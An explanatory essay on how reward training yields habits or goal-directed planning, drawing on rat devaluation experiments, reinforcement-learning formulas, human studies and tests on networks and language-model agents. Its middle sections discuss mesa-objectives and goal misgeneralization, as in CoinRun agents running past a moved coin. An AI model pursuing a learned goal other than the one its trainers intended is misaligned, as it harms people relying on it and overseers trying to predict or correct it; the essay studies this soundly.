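# When training produces goal-directed planning rather than habits

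## Habits, planning and what training selects

An animal, person or neural network trained by reward can learn to choose actions in two ways. It can recall a response that training has stored, or it can predict the results of the available actions and take the one with the best result. Psychologists have argued over this difference since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly using evidence from rats. The same question now arises for neural networks, because training a network by reward doesn't reveal which method it uses.

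In the standard experiment, a hungry rat learns over many sessions to press a lever quickly for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without the lever and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill and puts it off the pellets. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets. If its training was long enough, it presses as much as ever, yet Bouton (2021) notes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that it would reject a pellet if offered one. After shorter training, the illness makes a rat press less.

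The heavily trained rat shows a *habit*: a response that the situation triggers and that does not change at once when its outcome loses value. The other rat's pressing is *goal-directed*, so it changes without retraining when the outcome's value changes or when pressing stops producing the outcome. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) require that goal-directed behaviour reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and that the agent want that outcome at the moment of choice. People show both kinds of behaviour. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has just moved house and can plan a new route home from work, but may well take the turn for the old address while chatting to a passenger.

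### One decision computed two ways

These definitions concern only behaviour. To discuss what might go on inside the rat or a network, we need some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning to act from reward. The theory describes a task by its *states* (the situations an agent can be in), the *actions* available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the *reward* the agent receives along the way. A *policy* is the rule, stored or computed, that gives the agent's action in each state.

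A good policy has to look past the next reward, since an action that earns nothing now may lead somewhere better. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and following the policy π from then on, as the expected sum of later rewards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The example below leaves out γ because the rat's task is very short.

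Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, drew that task as a small decision tree. At the start, the rat can press the lever or put its head into the food tray. Pressing drops a pellet into the tray, and the rat can then take either action again. Only pressing and then going to the tray leads to food, which is worth 1. The table lists the four branches, and its last column shows what happens when the food turns bad.

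| State | Action | What follows | Reward in training | Cached value after training | Value by search once food is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Press lever | Pellet drops into tray | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start | Enter tray | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pellet in tray | Enter tray | Rat eats pellet | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Pellet in tray | Press lever | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One way to choose the first action is to work forward through the tree. Pressing leads to a pellet in the tray. From there, entering the tray earns 1 and pressing again earns 0, so the first press is worth 1, the value of its best continuation. Going straight to the tray is worth 0. This is *planning*, which means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of the alternatives at the time of decision. It requires both a *world model*, which is an internal representation of what follows from each action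 in each state, and a current value for each outcome.

The alternative does without the tree. The agent keeps a single number for each action in each state, a *cached value*, and corrects it by trial and error. A common rule for this, Q-learning, moves the stored number some fraction η of the way towards the reward just received plus the best stored number in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

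Suppose every value starts at 0 and η is one half. The first time the rat presses and then eats, the value of entering the tray rises to 0.5. The value of pressing stays at 0, because the press earned no reward itself and led to a state whose stored values were still 0. On the second run, the value of pressing rises to 0.25 and that of entering the tray to 0.75. On the third, they rise to 0.5 and 0.875. Both values approach 1 with further runs. Eventually, the rat compares nearly 1 with 0 at the start of a run and presses, as a planner would.

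*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the food becoming aversive by changing its reward from 1 to −1. This changes one entry for the planner, and its next search takes the change into account. A rat that finds a pellet now does best to leave it alone, which earns 0, so there is no longer any reason to press. The cached value of pressing is still 1. It is a running total with no record of what went into it, so, as Drummond and Niv point out, the agent cannot remove the part that came from the pellet. Only new experience can lower the value, and it does so slowly. The first aversive pellet lowers the value of entering the tray, and the value of pressing starts to fall only on the next run.

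Caching is useful because real decision trees are enormous. With ten actions to choose from at every step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing ten billion sequences, whereas a cached value takes one lookup. Daw and colleagues proposed that brains use both methods, caching for habits and tree search for goal-directed actions. This is a theory about mechanism, and the behavioural definitions don't depend on whether it is right.

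### Model-free training and what the trained network computes

In this literature, "model-free" can describe either a training algorithm or the computation by which the trained agent acts. *Model-free training* is reinforcement learning that adjusts an agent from reward without giving it a world model or a planner. When Q-learning fills in a table of four numbers, the trained agent must also be model-free, because it has only those numbers to act on. A large neural network is not limited in this way. Training adjusts its weights towards whatever earns reward, so if predicting consequences earns reward, the network may learn to predict them.

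An experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) shows how much a trained network's behavior can differ from the algorithm that trained it. The researchers used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on a task with two first moves. Move A led to room X three times in four and to room Y otherwise; move B had the opposite odds. In each episode, one room gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better room varied between episodes. Suppose the network plays A, lands in Y and gets a reward. An agent that only credits its last move will play A again, while one that accounts for the odds will switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to Y. The trained network showed the second pattern, which neuroscientists conventionally read as a sign of model-based control.

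The researchers warned that other interpretations were possible, and one is easy to construct. The odds never changed in this task, so a stored rule such as "after a reward in Y, play B" would produce the same choices without looking ahead. The experiment shows that model-free training can produce behaviour unlike that of a simple model-free learner, but not how the network produced it.

A theorem gives firmer ground for the claim that training can instil a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal, for instance "reach this state, then that one", and acts on it. Suppose that for every goal of up to n such stages, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Then its choices alone fix an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, and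 the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This comes to 0.1 for a transition that happens half the time and an agent that performs optimally on goals of up to 51 stages. The proof offers the agent either-or goals. The agent's choice shows which alternative it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of the transition's probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent was trained.

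Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state can act optimally with a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. An agent needs a world model only when its goals have several stages. Their theorem assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that do not.

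### Sensitivity, models and search

An agent's response to a change in the outcome is not enough to conclude that it has a world model, and a world model is not enough to conclude that the agent searches.

An agent can be sensitive to outcomes without searching. Carvalho and colleagues review a method, the *successor representation*, that caches predictions of which states will follow and stores rewards separately. For the rat, it would store the fact that pressing the lever leads, on average, to one pellet eaten. The agent values the press by multiplying that count by the current value of a pellet. If a pellet's value drops from 1 to −1, the value of pressing immediately drops too, and the rat stops, even though the agent has done no search and keeps no record of individual transitions. The method has two limitations. The stored count is of pellets eaten, so the press is valued at −1, whereas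 the planner valued it at 0 because it could leave the pellet in the tray. The count also becomes out of date if the experimenter disconnects the lever from the food supply.

World models can also exist without search. A rat that has wandered through a maze with no food in it will later learn the way to food faster than a rat new to the maze. Dolan and Dayan trace this finding to the early disputes over whether animals form mental maps. If they do, the rat had a map before it had anything to plan for. Similarly, Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem about general agents proves the policy contains a model but leaves open whether the agent uses it for planning. Having a world model implies even less about planning when the term is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the term's meaning is "surprisingly ambiguous" and that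 even a plain policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model.

An agent can search and still miss a change in the outcome's value. Planners rarely follow every branch to its end in practice. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe a common compromise, which is to search a few steps and use cached values for the rest. A rat that searches only one step ahead correctly predicts that pressing will bring a pellet, but it then looks up the cached value of having a pellet in the tray, which is still 1 after devaluation, and presses. So neither passing nor failing a devaluation test shows for certain whether a rat or a network is planning.

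For networks, this means looking inside. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did so for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* sets three requirements for planning: the agent forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. The predictions need not come from a separate, explicit world model. *Learned search* is a procedure of this kind that training has produced inside a network. It generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and selects among them.

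### The training objective and the search objective

A search needs a criterion for ranking its candidates. When a network learns to search, this criterion, the *search objective*, develops during training and isn't written by the programmer. The programmer chooses the *training objective*, the reward used to adjust the network's weights. Training favors a search objective only to the extent that it leads to high reward in the situations that come up during training.

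*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which training rewards, from the mesa-objective, which the trained agent pursues. It gives the example of an agent that learns to run mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so searching for doors and searching for red things would earn identical rewards, and nobody could tell from the training record which search the agent had learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that had learned to search for red things would still navigate well, but to a red object instead of a door.

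Recent experiments have shown this sort of divergence, at least in behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained agents, when tested in situations outside their training, favoured objects that shared particular features with their training goal, and that some features influenced their choices more than others. When a second stage of training dropped a feature from the goal, the agents kept the preference for it that they had learned in the first stage. Either a search or a collection of habits could produce such preferences, and it is not possible to tell which from the agents' choices alone.

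The difference matters because a network of stored responses has no search objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare such systems to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running any procedure aimed at doing so. An observer can always make up an objective that fits the behaviour of a bottle cap or a habit, but nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Researchers have to test a habitual maze-runner among blue doors to find out what it will do there, and they have to retrain its responses to correct it. If the maze-runner searches, some part of the network may hold the standard it uses to rank routes. Researchers who could read that standard could predict where the agent will go in new mazes, and if they could change it, they might send the agent to doors without affecting its skill at mazes.

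Whether that prospect is realistic depends on what training selects. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and Hubinger and colleagues see no reason for training to produce a search there; they expect training to favour search more as tasks become more varied. The central question is which tasks and training conditions lead a network to search rather than store its responses. The longest record of evidence on this comes from brains, provided researchers can tell from an animal's behaviour which method it is using.

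## How to test whether behaviour is goal-directed

A rat will keep pressing a lever that delivers a reward whether it is planning or acting from habit. To tell which, an experimenter changes either the value of the outcome or the link between the action and the outcome, then checks whether the rat changes its pressing before it has had a chance to relearn, as a planner would.

### Changing the outcome or its link to the action

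The simplest devaluation experiment, in which illness puts a rat off its pellets, has a loophole. The rat might press less because it still feels unwell, or because it has come to dislike the whole box. Adams and Dickinson closed this loophole in 1981 with a design that Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrives free, whatever the rat does.
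2. The experimenter takes the lever away and makes the rat ill after it eats one of the two kinds, until it refuses that kind.
3. The lever returns, but no pellets follow. The experimenter counts the presses.

The rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind free. Each rat then became ill after eating one of the two kinds and came to dislike it. In the final test, the lever produced no pellets, because a rat that earned a pellet it disliked could learn from it to stop pressing, and then even a habit would weaken. Although every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a food, those that disliked the earned pellets pressed less than those that disliked the free ones, so they knew which pellet the lever produced.

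*Contingency degradation* removes the link between an action and its reward without changing the reward itself. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a food pellet in each second that it presses a lever, and no chance in each second that it waits. The experimenter then raises the chance for waiting to 5%. The pellets taste just as good, and a press is just as likely to be followed by one, but pressing no longer gains the rat anything. A rat that plans with an up-to-date world model should press less. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, treat insensitivity to such changes as the hallmark of habit.

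Degradation is the harder test to interpret because pellets keep arriving during it. A rat that relies on cached values will also slow down eventually, once its stored value for waiting matches its stored value for pressing. Experimenters therefore have to measure how fast pressing falls, or add a final session without pellets.

### What rats do

Adams first reported in 1982 that rats stop passing the devaluation test after long training, and other laboratories have since replicated this several times. There are exceptions, including rats that stayed sensitive to devaluation through 20 sessions. Perez and Dickinson suspect that the change depends on how regular the pressing has become, since a rat that always presses at the same rate never experiences the effect of pressing faster or slower.

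The reward schedule also matters. The first attempts to show a devaluation effect in lever-pressing rats all failed. They all used interval schedules, on which a press produces a pellet only after some time has passed since the last one. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched the chance of a pellet per press across the two schedules, and only the ratio-trained rats pressed more slowly after devaluation.

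Rats stay goal-directed even on an interval schedule when they have two actions with different outcomes. In a 2010 experiment, Kosaki and Dickinson gave one group of rats two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution. A second group had a single lever that earned one of these foods, while the other food arrived free at the same rate. When the experimenters devalued one food, rats in the two-lever group pressed the lever for that food less, even if it was the only lever present during the test. Rats in the single-lever group pressed just as much whichever food was devalued. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone can't explain the single-lever group's habit.

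Animals can also be insensitive to a drop in the reward's value before a habit has formed. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and then let them eat their fill of the reward before the test. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed the lever less. Two days is hardly enough to form a habit, and the rats trained for that long may not yet have learned that pressing the lever produced the reward.

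An animal can perform some responses out of habit and others in a goal-directed way during the same task. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice's lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation after long training, while their licking and checking for food stayed sensitive. It is therefore safer to call a particular response habitual than to call a whole animal or network habitual.

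### Trying to make habits in people

If repetition turns a rat's actions into habits, it should do the same for people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that it did. They trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, then let them eat their fill of one snack. Volunteers trained over three days kept pressing for that snack, while those trained for one day cut back. This was still the only such result in people in 2018, when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining.

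| Experiment | People | Outcome and how it lost its value | Brief training | Extended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Shock to the wrist; electrode disconnected | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| 1B | 72 | Loud noise; earpiece removed | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| 2 | 43 | Coins; announced market crash | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| 3A | 64 | Snacks; eating to fullness | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
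| 3B | 51 | Snacks; eating to fullness | 1 day, 16 blocks | 3 days, 96 blocks |

In the shock experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to the left or right wrist. After the experimenter disconnected one electrode, people cut their responses by 74% on that side and 2% on the other. Extra training did not reliably change this pattern. The noise experiment came closest to the predicted result, but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with half as much. Experiments 3A and 3B, which copied Tricomi's procedure, also found no effect of training.

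Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues also replicated Tricomi's study and found no effect of training length. But most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued food, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that the food had not really lost its value. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned, and some may have wanted it for later. The researchers repeated the experiment with money, so that responding for the devalued outcome now meant a loss. Most of the 107 participants then behaved in a goal-directed way after either amount of training. Apparent habits were more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions or for whom the devaluation had worked poorly. I find this explanation hard to dismiss because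 a reanalysis of the two earlier datasets also found that apparent habits depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

Researchers have since produced habits in people by other means. In a forced-response task described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people gave the old, trained response when they had to answer very quickly, but behaved in a goal-directed way when they had longer to prepare. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on a mobile app and found that habits grew with the length of training. However, the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, despite getting the most practice and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after one session of about an hour, but the first version of its task excluded about half the participants, and its results have not yet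 been compared with those of other habit tasks.

### The two-step task

The two-step task gives a little evidence on every trial, whereas devaluation gives a single result at the end of training. In the version that Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a player chooses one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets, and picks one of two aliens there, who may give the player treasure. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other planet 30% of the time (a rare one). Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

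Suppose ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the blue one. For simplicity, each planet has a single value, and every value starts at 0.5. The player takes ship A, lands on the blue planet by a rare transition, and gets treasure. Each learner then moves the relevant estimate halfway towards 1.

A model-free learner updates only the value of the ship it chose. Ship A's value rises to 0.75 and ship B's stays at 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

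A planner credits the blue planet, whose value rises to 0.75, and then works out what each ship offers:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

Suppose a learner chooses ship A, which rarely flies to the blue planet, but this time it lands there and the learner gets a reward. A model-free learner chooses A again, while a planner switches to B, the ship more likely to return to blue. If the blue planet had given no reward, the model-free learner would have switched to B and the planner would have stayed with A. After common transitions, both learners repeat a rewarded choice and switch after an unrewarded one, so only the rare transitions distinguish them. Kool and colleagues report that people's choices show a mixture of the two patterns.

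### What passing a test leaves open

A learner can make the planner's choice on this task without planning. A learner that uses the successor representation would store predictions of later states, which here are the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 for each ship. Multiplying these by the planets' current values and adding the results again gives 0.575 and 0.675, so this learner also switches to B.

Changing the second leg of a route can distinguish a planner from a learner that uses a successor representation, which stores counts of the states that usually follow each choice. Suppose ship A always stops at station 1 and then flies to the red planet, ship B stops at station 2 and then flies to the blue planet, and only the red planet gives a reward. The experimenter then starts the player at the stations, without the ships, and lets the player find that station 1 now leads to blue and station 2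 to red. Back at the start, a planner combines the old first leg with the new second leg and takes B. The successor learner still predicts that A leads to red, so it takes A until it has flown the whole route again. The test may fail to separate the two if the successor learner replays old experience before returning to the start, because replay could update its stored counts in time.

Simple stored rules can also pass the test, so the choices of the recurrent network described earlier were inconclusive. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based on the two-step task. An agent using one such strategy takes the planet where it last found treasure as a cue and learns by trial and error which ship tends to lead to treasure after each cue.

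*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang et al., 2018) extended the work on recurrent networks and found that signals inside the network also looked model-based, since the prediction errors calculated from its value estimates resembled a planner's. But a network that has learned the right response to each recent history would also learn accurate values for those histories, so its prediction errors could resemble a planner's without any search.

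One remedy is to change which ship usually goes where. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version of the task in which a cue announces such reversals. A single rule such as "after treasure on blue, take B" fails whenever the ships have swapped, though a rule with one entry for each cue would still work. In a task this small, some larger set of stored responses can always copy the planner. Success is evidence against stored responses only when it follows a change that the agent had no chance to memorise in training.

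### What failing a test leaves open

An agent can fail a devaluation test without using cached values. Miller and colleagues propose that habits store no values. In their model, each time an agent takes an action in a situation, it becomes more likely to take that action there again, whether or not a reward follows. A separate goal-directed system learns from reward, and the habit system learns to repeat the actions that the goal-directed system often chooses.

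In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never, and the two were swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon valued B more highly. The habit system kept favouring A until long after the swap, and began to favour B only once the agent had been choosing it consistently. This kind of value-free habit is as insensitive to devaluation as a cached value, but it would respond differently to correction. Bad outcomes lower a cached value directly, whereas a value-free habit fades only when something else makes the agent act differently.

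The app experiment gives this proposal some support. In an exploratory analysis, players who relied more on model-free learning tended to be goal-directed rather than habitual after devaluation. This counts against the usual view that habits come from model-free learning, and it fits Miller and colleagues' view that model-free and model-based learning are both goal-directed.

A failure can also come from weak planning rather than strong habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that the standard tests measure only the balance between the two. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes. Because extra training had so little effect on healthy people, the researchers lean towards attributing the patients' behaviour to a fault in goal-directed control.

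### A wrong goal or a misplaced habit

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers described this as competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but it might equally be a well-practised habit of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way.

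Devaluing the coin would not show whether the network's behaviour is goal-directed. A rat keeps learning after training, so it can find out that a pellet makes it ill by eating it. But researchers usually freeze a network's weights before testing it, and many networks receive information about reward only through weight updates during training. If the programmer changes the coin's reward from 1 to −1 after freezing such a network, the change cannot affect its behaviour, however well it plans.

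A fair test must give the agent a way to learn the outcome's new value. A network with memory could encounter the bad outcome earlier in the same episode, away from the action that normally earns it. Otherwise, researchers could briefly resume training, starting the agent beside the coin and deducting points when it touches the coin. Those weight updates might also disrupt the agent's running for reasons unrelated to the coin, so a second copy of the agent should get the same treatment with an object that running never earned. The free pellets served as the same kind of control in Adams and Dickinson's experiment.

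Moving the coin was a different kind of change, and a frozen agent could respond to it because the coin's position was on the screen. An agent that planned to reach the coin should have stopped for it. The result therefore counts against the coin as a search objective, but it does not show that the agent was searching for the end of the level. Changes to the level's layout could separate the remaining possibilities, provided that the end wall is in view:

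| Layout | Habit of running right | Habit of approaching the end wall on sight | Search for a route to the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on the right, path clear | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Wall on the left, path clear | Runs right | Runs left | Runs left |
| Wall on the right, direct path a dead end, open route starting to the left | Enters the dead end | Enters the dead end | Takes the route to the left |

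The original experiment resembles the first row, where all three agents do the same thing. The second row would detect a simple habit of running right. Only the third requires the agent to move away from the wall to reach it. The detour would have to be of a kind that never came up in training, because otherwise a stored response could handle it. An agent that enters the dead end might still be a planner that never learned to climb leftwards. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for behavioural measures in general, since consistent failure may reflect limited ability. The researchers would need to confirm separately that the agent can make the leftward moves.

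### Tests on language models

The same paper tested a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. The agent still performed well when the researchers rearranged the grid without changing the task's difficulty, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But it was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. An agent that responds to appearance would make that kind of error, but a planner that misreads its instructions might too.

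Persistence is a poorer guide to goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considered counting how many times a model measures a block's height before settling on an estimate, on the reasoning that a more goal-directed model would make more effort. But language models can get stuck repeating the same output, and the paper acknowledges that the count cannot distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

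In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a full devaluation experiment, which they have not run. Two identical copies of an agent would learn from reward which responses to make to which cues, one trained briefly and the other at length. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback. They would also check whether each copy had retained the link between each response and its outcome.

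Unlike rats, language models have been trained on text about habits, so an agent might reproduce the expected pattern because it has been described there. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore have models from other developers predict the results in advance, and would give a written account of the agent's later training to a copy that had not undergone it. If the predictions are right, or that copy behaves like the trained agent, the behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of that training.

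Because simple tasks have many possible solutions, the experimenters would rely most on an intervention inside the network. They would silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response, then repeat the test. If a strong habit had been overriding the agent's knowledge of outcomes, the agent should now stop responding for the worthless outcome. If that knowledge was weak, silencing the pathway should not restore the agent's sensitivity to the outcome's value. The experiment can work only if researchers can tell the agent's habitual and goal-directed components apart.

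## Choosing the controller with the more certain values

A rat trained for a long time on one lever and one food presses from habit, while a rat with less training, or with two levers and two foods, stays goal-directed. Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by treating *arbitration*, the process that decides whether a habit or a plan controls the next action, as a statistical problem. In their model, the brain values actions by both caching and tree search, and acts on whichever estimate is likely to be more accurate.

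### Two estimates of one value

The model has two controllers. The tree controller, which Daw and colleagues place mainly in the prefrontal cortex, learns a world model and searches it. The cache controller, which they place in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stores values and looks them up. Both estimate the probability that the rat will eventually get a reward if it takes a given action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. They have the same aim and differ only in method, whereas some economists had described a rational planner struggling with an impulsive rival.

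Each controller also estimates how far off its value might be. It holds a probability distribution over the possible values, using the mean as its estimate and the variance as its measure of uncertainty. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how often pressing a lever produces a reward. After one reward in two presses, its estimate is one half, with a variance of 0.05. After 50 rewards in 100 presses, its estimate is still one half, but the variance is only 0.0024. The extra presses make the agent more certain of the reward rate, though the outcome of each press is as random as before.

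When the rat has to act, the model proceeds in three steps:

1. For each available action, it compares the variances of the two controllers' estimates.
2. It takes the mean from the controller with the lower variance as the action's value, Q(s, a), even if the other controller's estimate is higher.
3. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). A larger β makes the rat choose the best action more consistently.

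The comparison happens separately for each action, so a rat can press the lever from habit and then enter the food tray because it wants the food.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

At the start of training, both controllers have no experience of the task and are equally uncertain. The cache learns slowly because information about a reward moves back one step at a time, as in the Q-learning example. The value of pressing depends on the value of entering the tray, so it is unreliable until that value settles. The tree controller learns more from the same trials because whatever it learns about one transition or one food immediately affects every value that depends on it.

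The planning controller's weakness is that it skips branches when searching a large tree, which leads to errors. Daw and colleagues represented these errors with *computational noise*, an extra variance that builds up with each step of search, rather than simulating the skipping. The cache has almost no computational noise because it only looks up a number.

If the task never changed, training would keep reducing the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. But under the model's assumption that the task may change at any time, old trials gradually become less relevant, and both variances level off above zero. This hurts the cache more because it learns less from the trials that are still relevant.

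### The crossover during training

A small example with invented numbers shows how control can pass from one controller to the other. Let n be the number of trials that still count, which rises with training but never goes above 50. Let k be the number of search steps from the action to the food, which is 2 for pressing the lever and 1 for entering the tray. Suppose the variances are:

Tree: 0.1/n + 0.005k

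Cache: (0.3 + 0.1k)/n

| Action | Trials that count | Tree variance | Cache variance | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press lever, early | 10 | 0.020 | 0.050 | Tree |
| Press lever, late | 50 | 0.012 | 0.010 | Cache |
| Enter tray, early | 10 | 0.015 | 0.040 | Tree |
| Enter tray, late | 50 | 0.007 | 0.008 | Tree |
| Press lever, late, with two actions and two foods | 25 | 0.014 | 0.020 | Tree |

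For the lever press, the two controllers' value estimates have equal variance at 40 trials. After that, the tree's estimates are less certain, because its two-step search adds noise that training can't remove, and this outweighs its better use of data. For entering the tray, the variances would be equal at 60 trials, but only 50 ever count, so the tree keeps control. With two actions and two foods, the rat divides its experience between them, so each action has about 25 relevant trials and the lever press never reaches 40.

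Daw and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated full Bayesian versions of both controllers. Over 250 runs with one lever and one food, the tree had the lower variance for both actions early in training. The cache later took over the lever press, but the tree kept control of entering the tray. When the researchers devalued the food, the overtrained simulated rats went on pressing but became less inclined to enter the tray. In 1,000 runs with a lever and a chain that earned different foods, the tree kept control of both actions throughout.

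The match with real rats is good for lever pressing but less certain for tray entries. In the main experiment on overtrained rats, devaluation reduced tray entries, but the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled intact rats with two groups that had brain lesions. Few other experiments had measured this effect.

Lesion studies also support the idea that two controllers learn side by side. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation no matter how long they train, while damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training. Inactivating a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, restores goal-directed pressing in rats that had already formed the habit, so the habit had evidently not erased their knowledge of what the lever produced.

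### What the model predicts

Several predictions follow from the two variances. Scarce data favour planning, whether the animal is new to the task, has many actions and outcomes to learn about, or faces a task that keeps changing. A short distance to the reward also favours planning, because a short search adds little noise. Anything that makes searching harder, such as a second task that uses working memory, should favour habit.

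Daw and colleagues also expect caching to do relatively well in tasks where one state can lead at random to any of several others, and search to do better in tasks where states follow in a line or several lead into one.

For some actions, devaluing a food has no effect unless the rat has already eaten the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the rat has to eat the food to learn its new value. In the model, the tree controller already has the new value, and eating the food confirms it, which lowers the controller's variance and can give it control. The model therefore predicts that a rat whose cache controller has been disabled will stop pressing for the devalued food without having tasted it in that state, while the usual explanation predicts that the rat would still need to taste it.

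### Volatile and noisy rewards

Rewards can be unpredictable because their true level drifts over time (*volatility*) or because individual rewards scatter around a steady level (*noise*). In *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, Simon and Daw worked out how each affects the two methods.

They considered an action that leads to one of two end states with equal probability. A planner that knows these odds tracks the reward in each end state separately and averages the two. A cache records only what followed the action each time, so the gap between the two end states looks like extra noise. If σ² is the average squared drift per step, ε² is the variance of the noise and d is the gap, the lowest variance each can reach is:

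Planner: ½ [σ² + σ√(σ² + 4ε²)]

Cache: ½ [σ² + σ√(σ² + 4ε² + d²)]

With σ = 0.1, d = 1 and no noise, these come to 0.010 for the planner and 0.055 for the cache. Raising ε to 1 increases them to 0.105 and 0.117, so heavy noise nearly eliminates the planner's advantage. In a completely static task, a cache finds the best policy almost as fast as a planner. As volatility rises, the planner's advantage in picking the best action grows, until the rewards change too fast for either to follow. Planning should therefore help most when rewards change often and contain little noise. Simulations of larger random tasks, with eight states, gave the same result.

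The formula is hard to reconcile with the prediction about randomly branching tasks, because in the formula a random transition makes the cache less reliable but doesn't affect the planner. Simon and Daw acknowledge that random branching also makes planning harder, since the planner has to average over a number of paths that grows exponentially with depth.

The researchers tested the theory on people using a disc with four positions, each offering a left and a right button. A press earned between zero and five coins and usually turned the disc to the neighbouring position, but 30% of the time it turned somewhere else. Each of 50 people made 500 choices under one combination of volatility and noise. The researchers then compared two influences on whether a person repeated the previous choice. One was the latest reward seen at the position where the button usually leads, which a planner should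 use. The other was the reward that followed the previous choice, wherever the disc had turned, which a cache should use.

Both rewards influenced people's choices. The cache had less influence among people with more volatile rewards, and the planner had less influence among people with noisier rewards. In each case, the other system's influence was about the same. The balance shifted as predicted, although volatility did not make people plan more in absolute terms. The analysis used only the most recent rewards, so a change in how fast people learned could look like a change in method. Simon and Daw think this unlikely because each manipulation would have had to change the learning rate of a different system.

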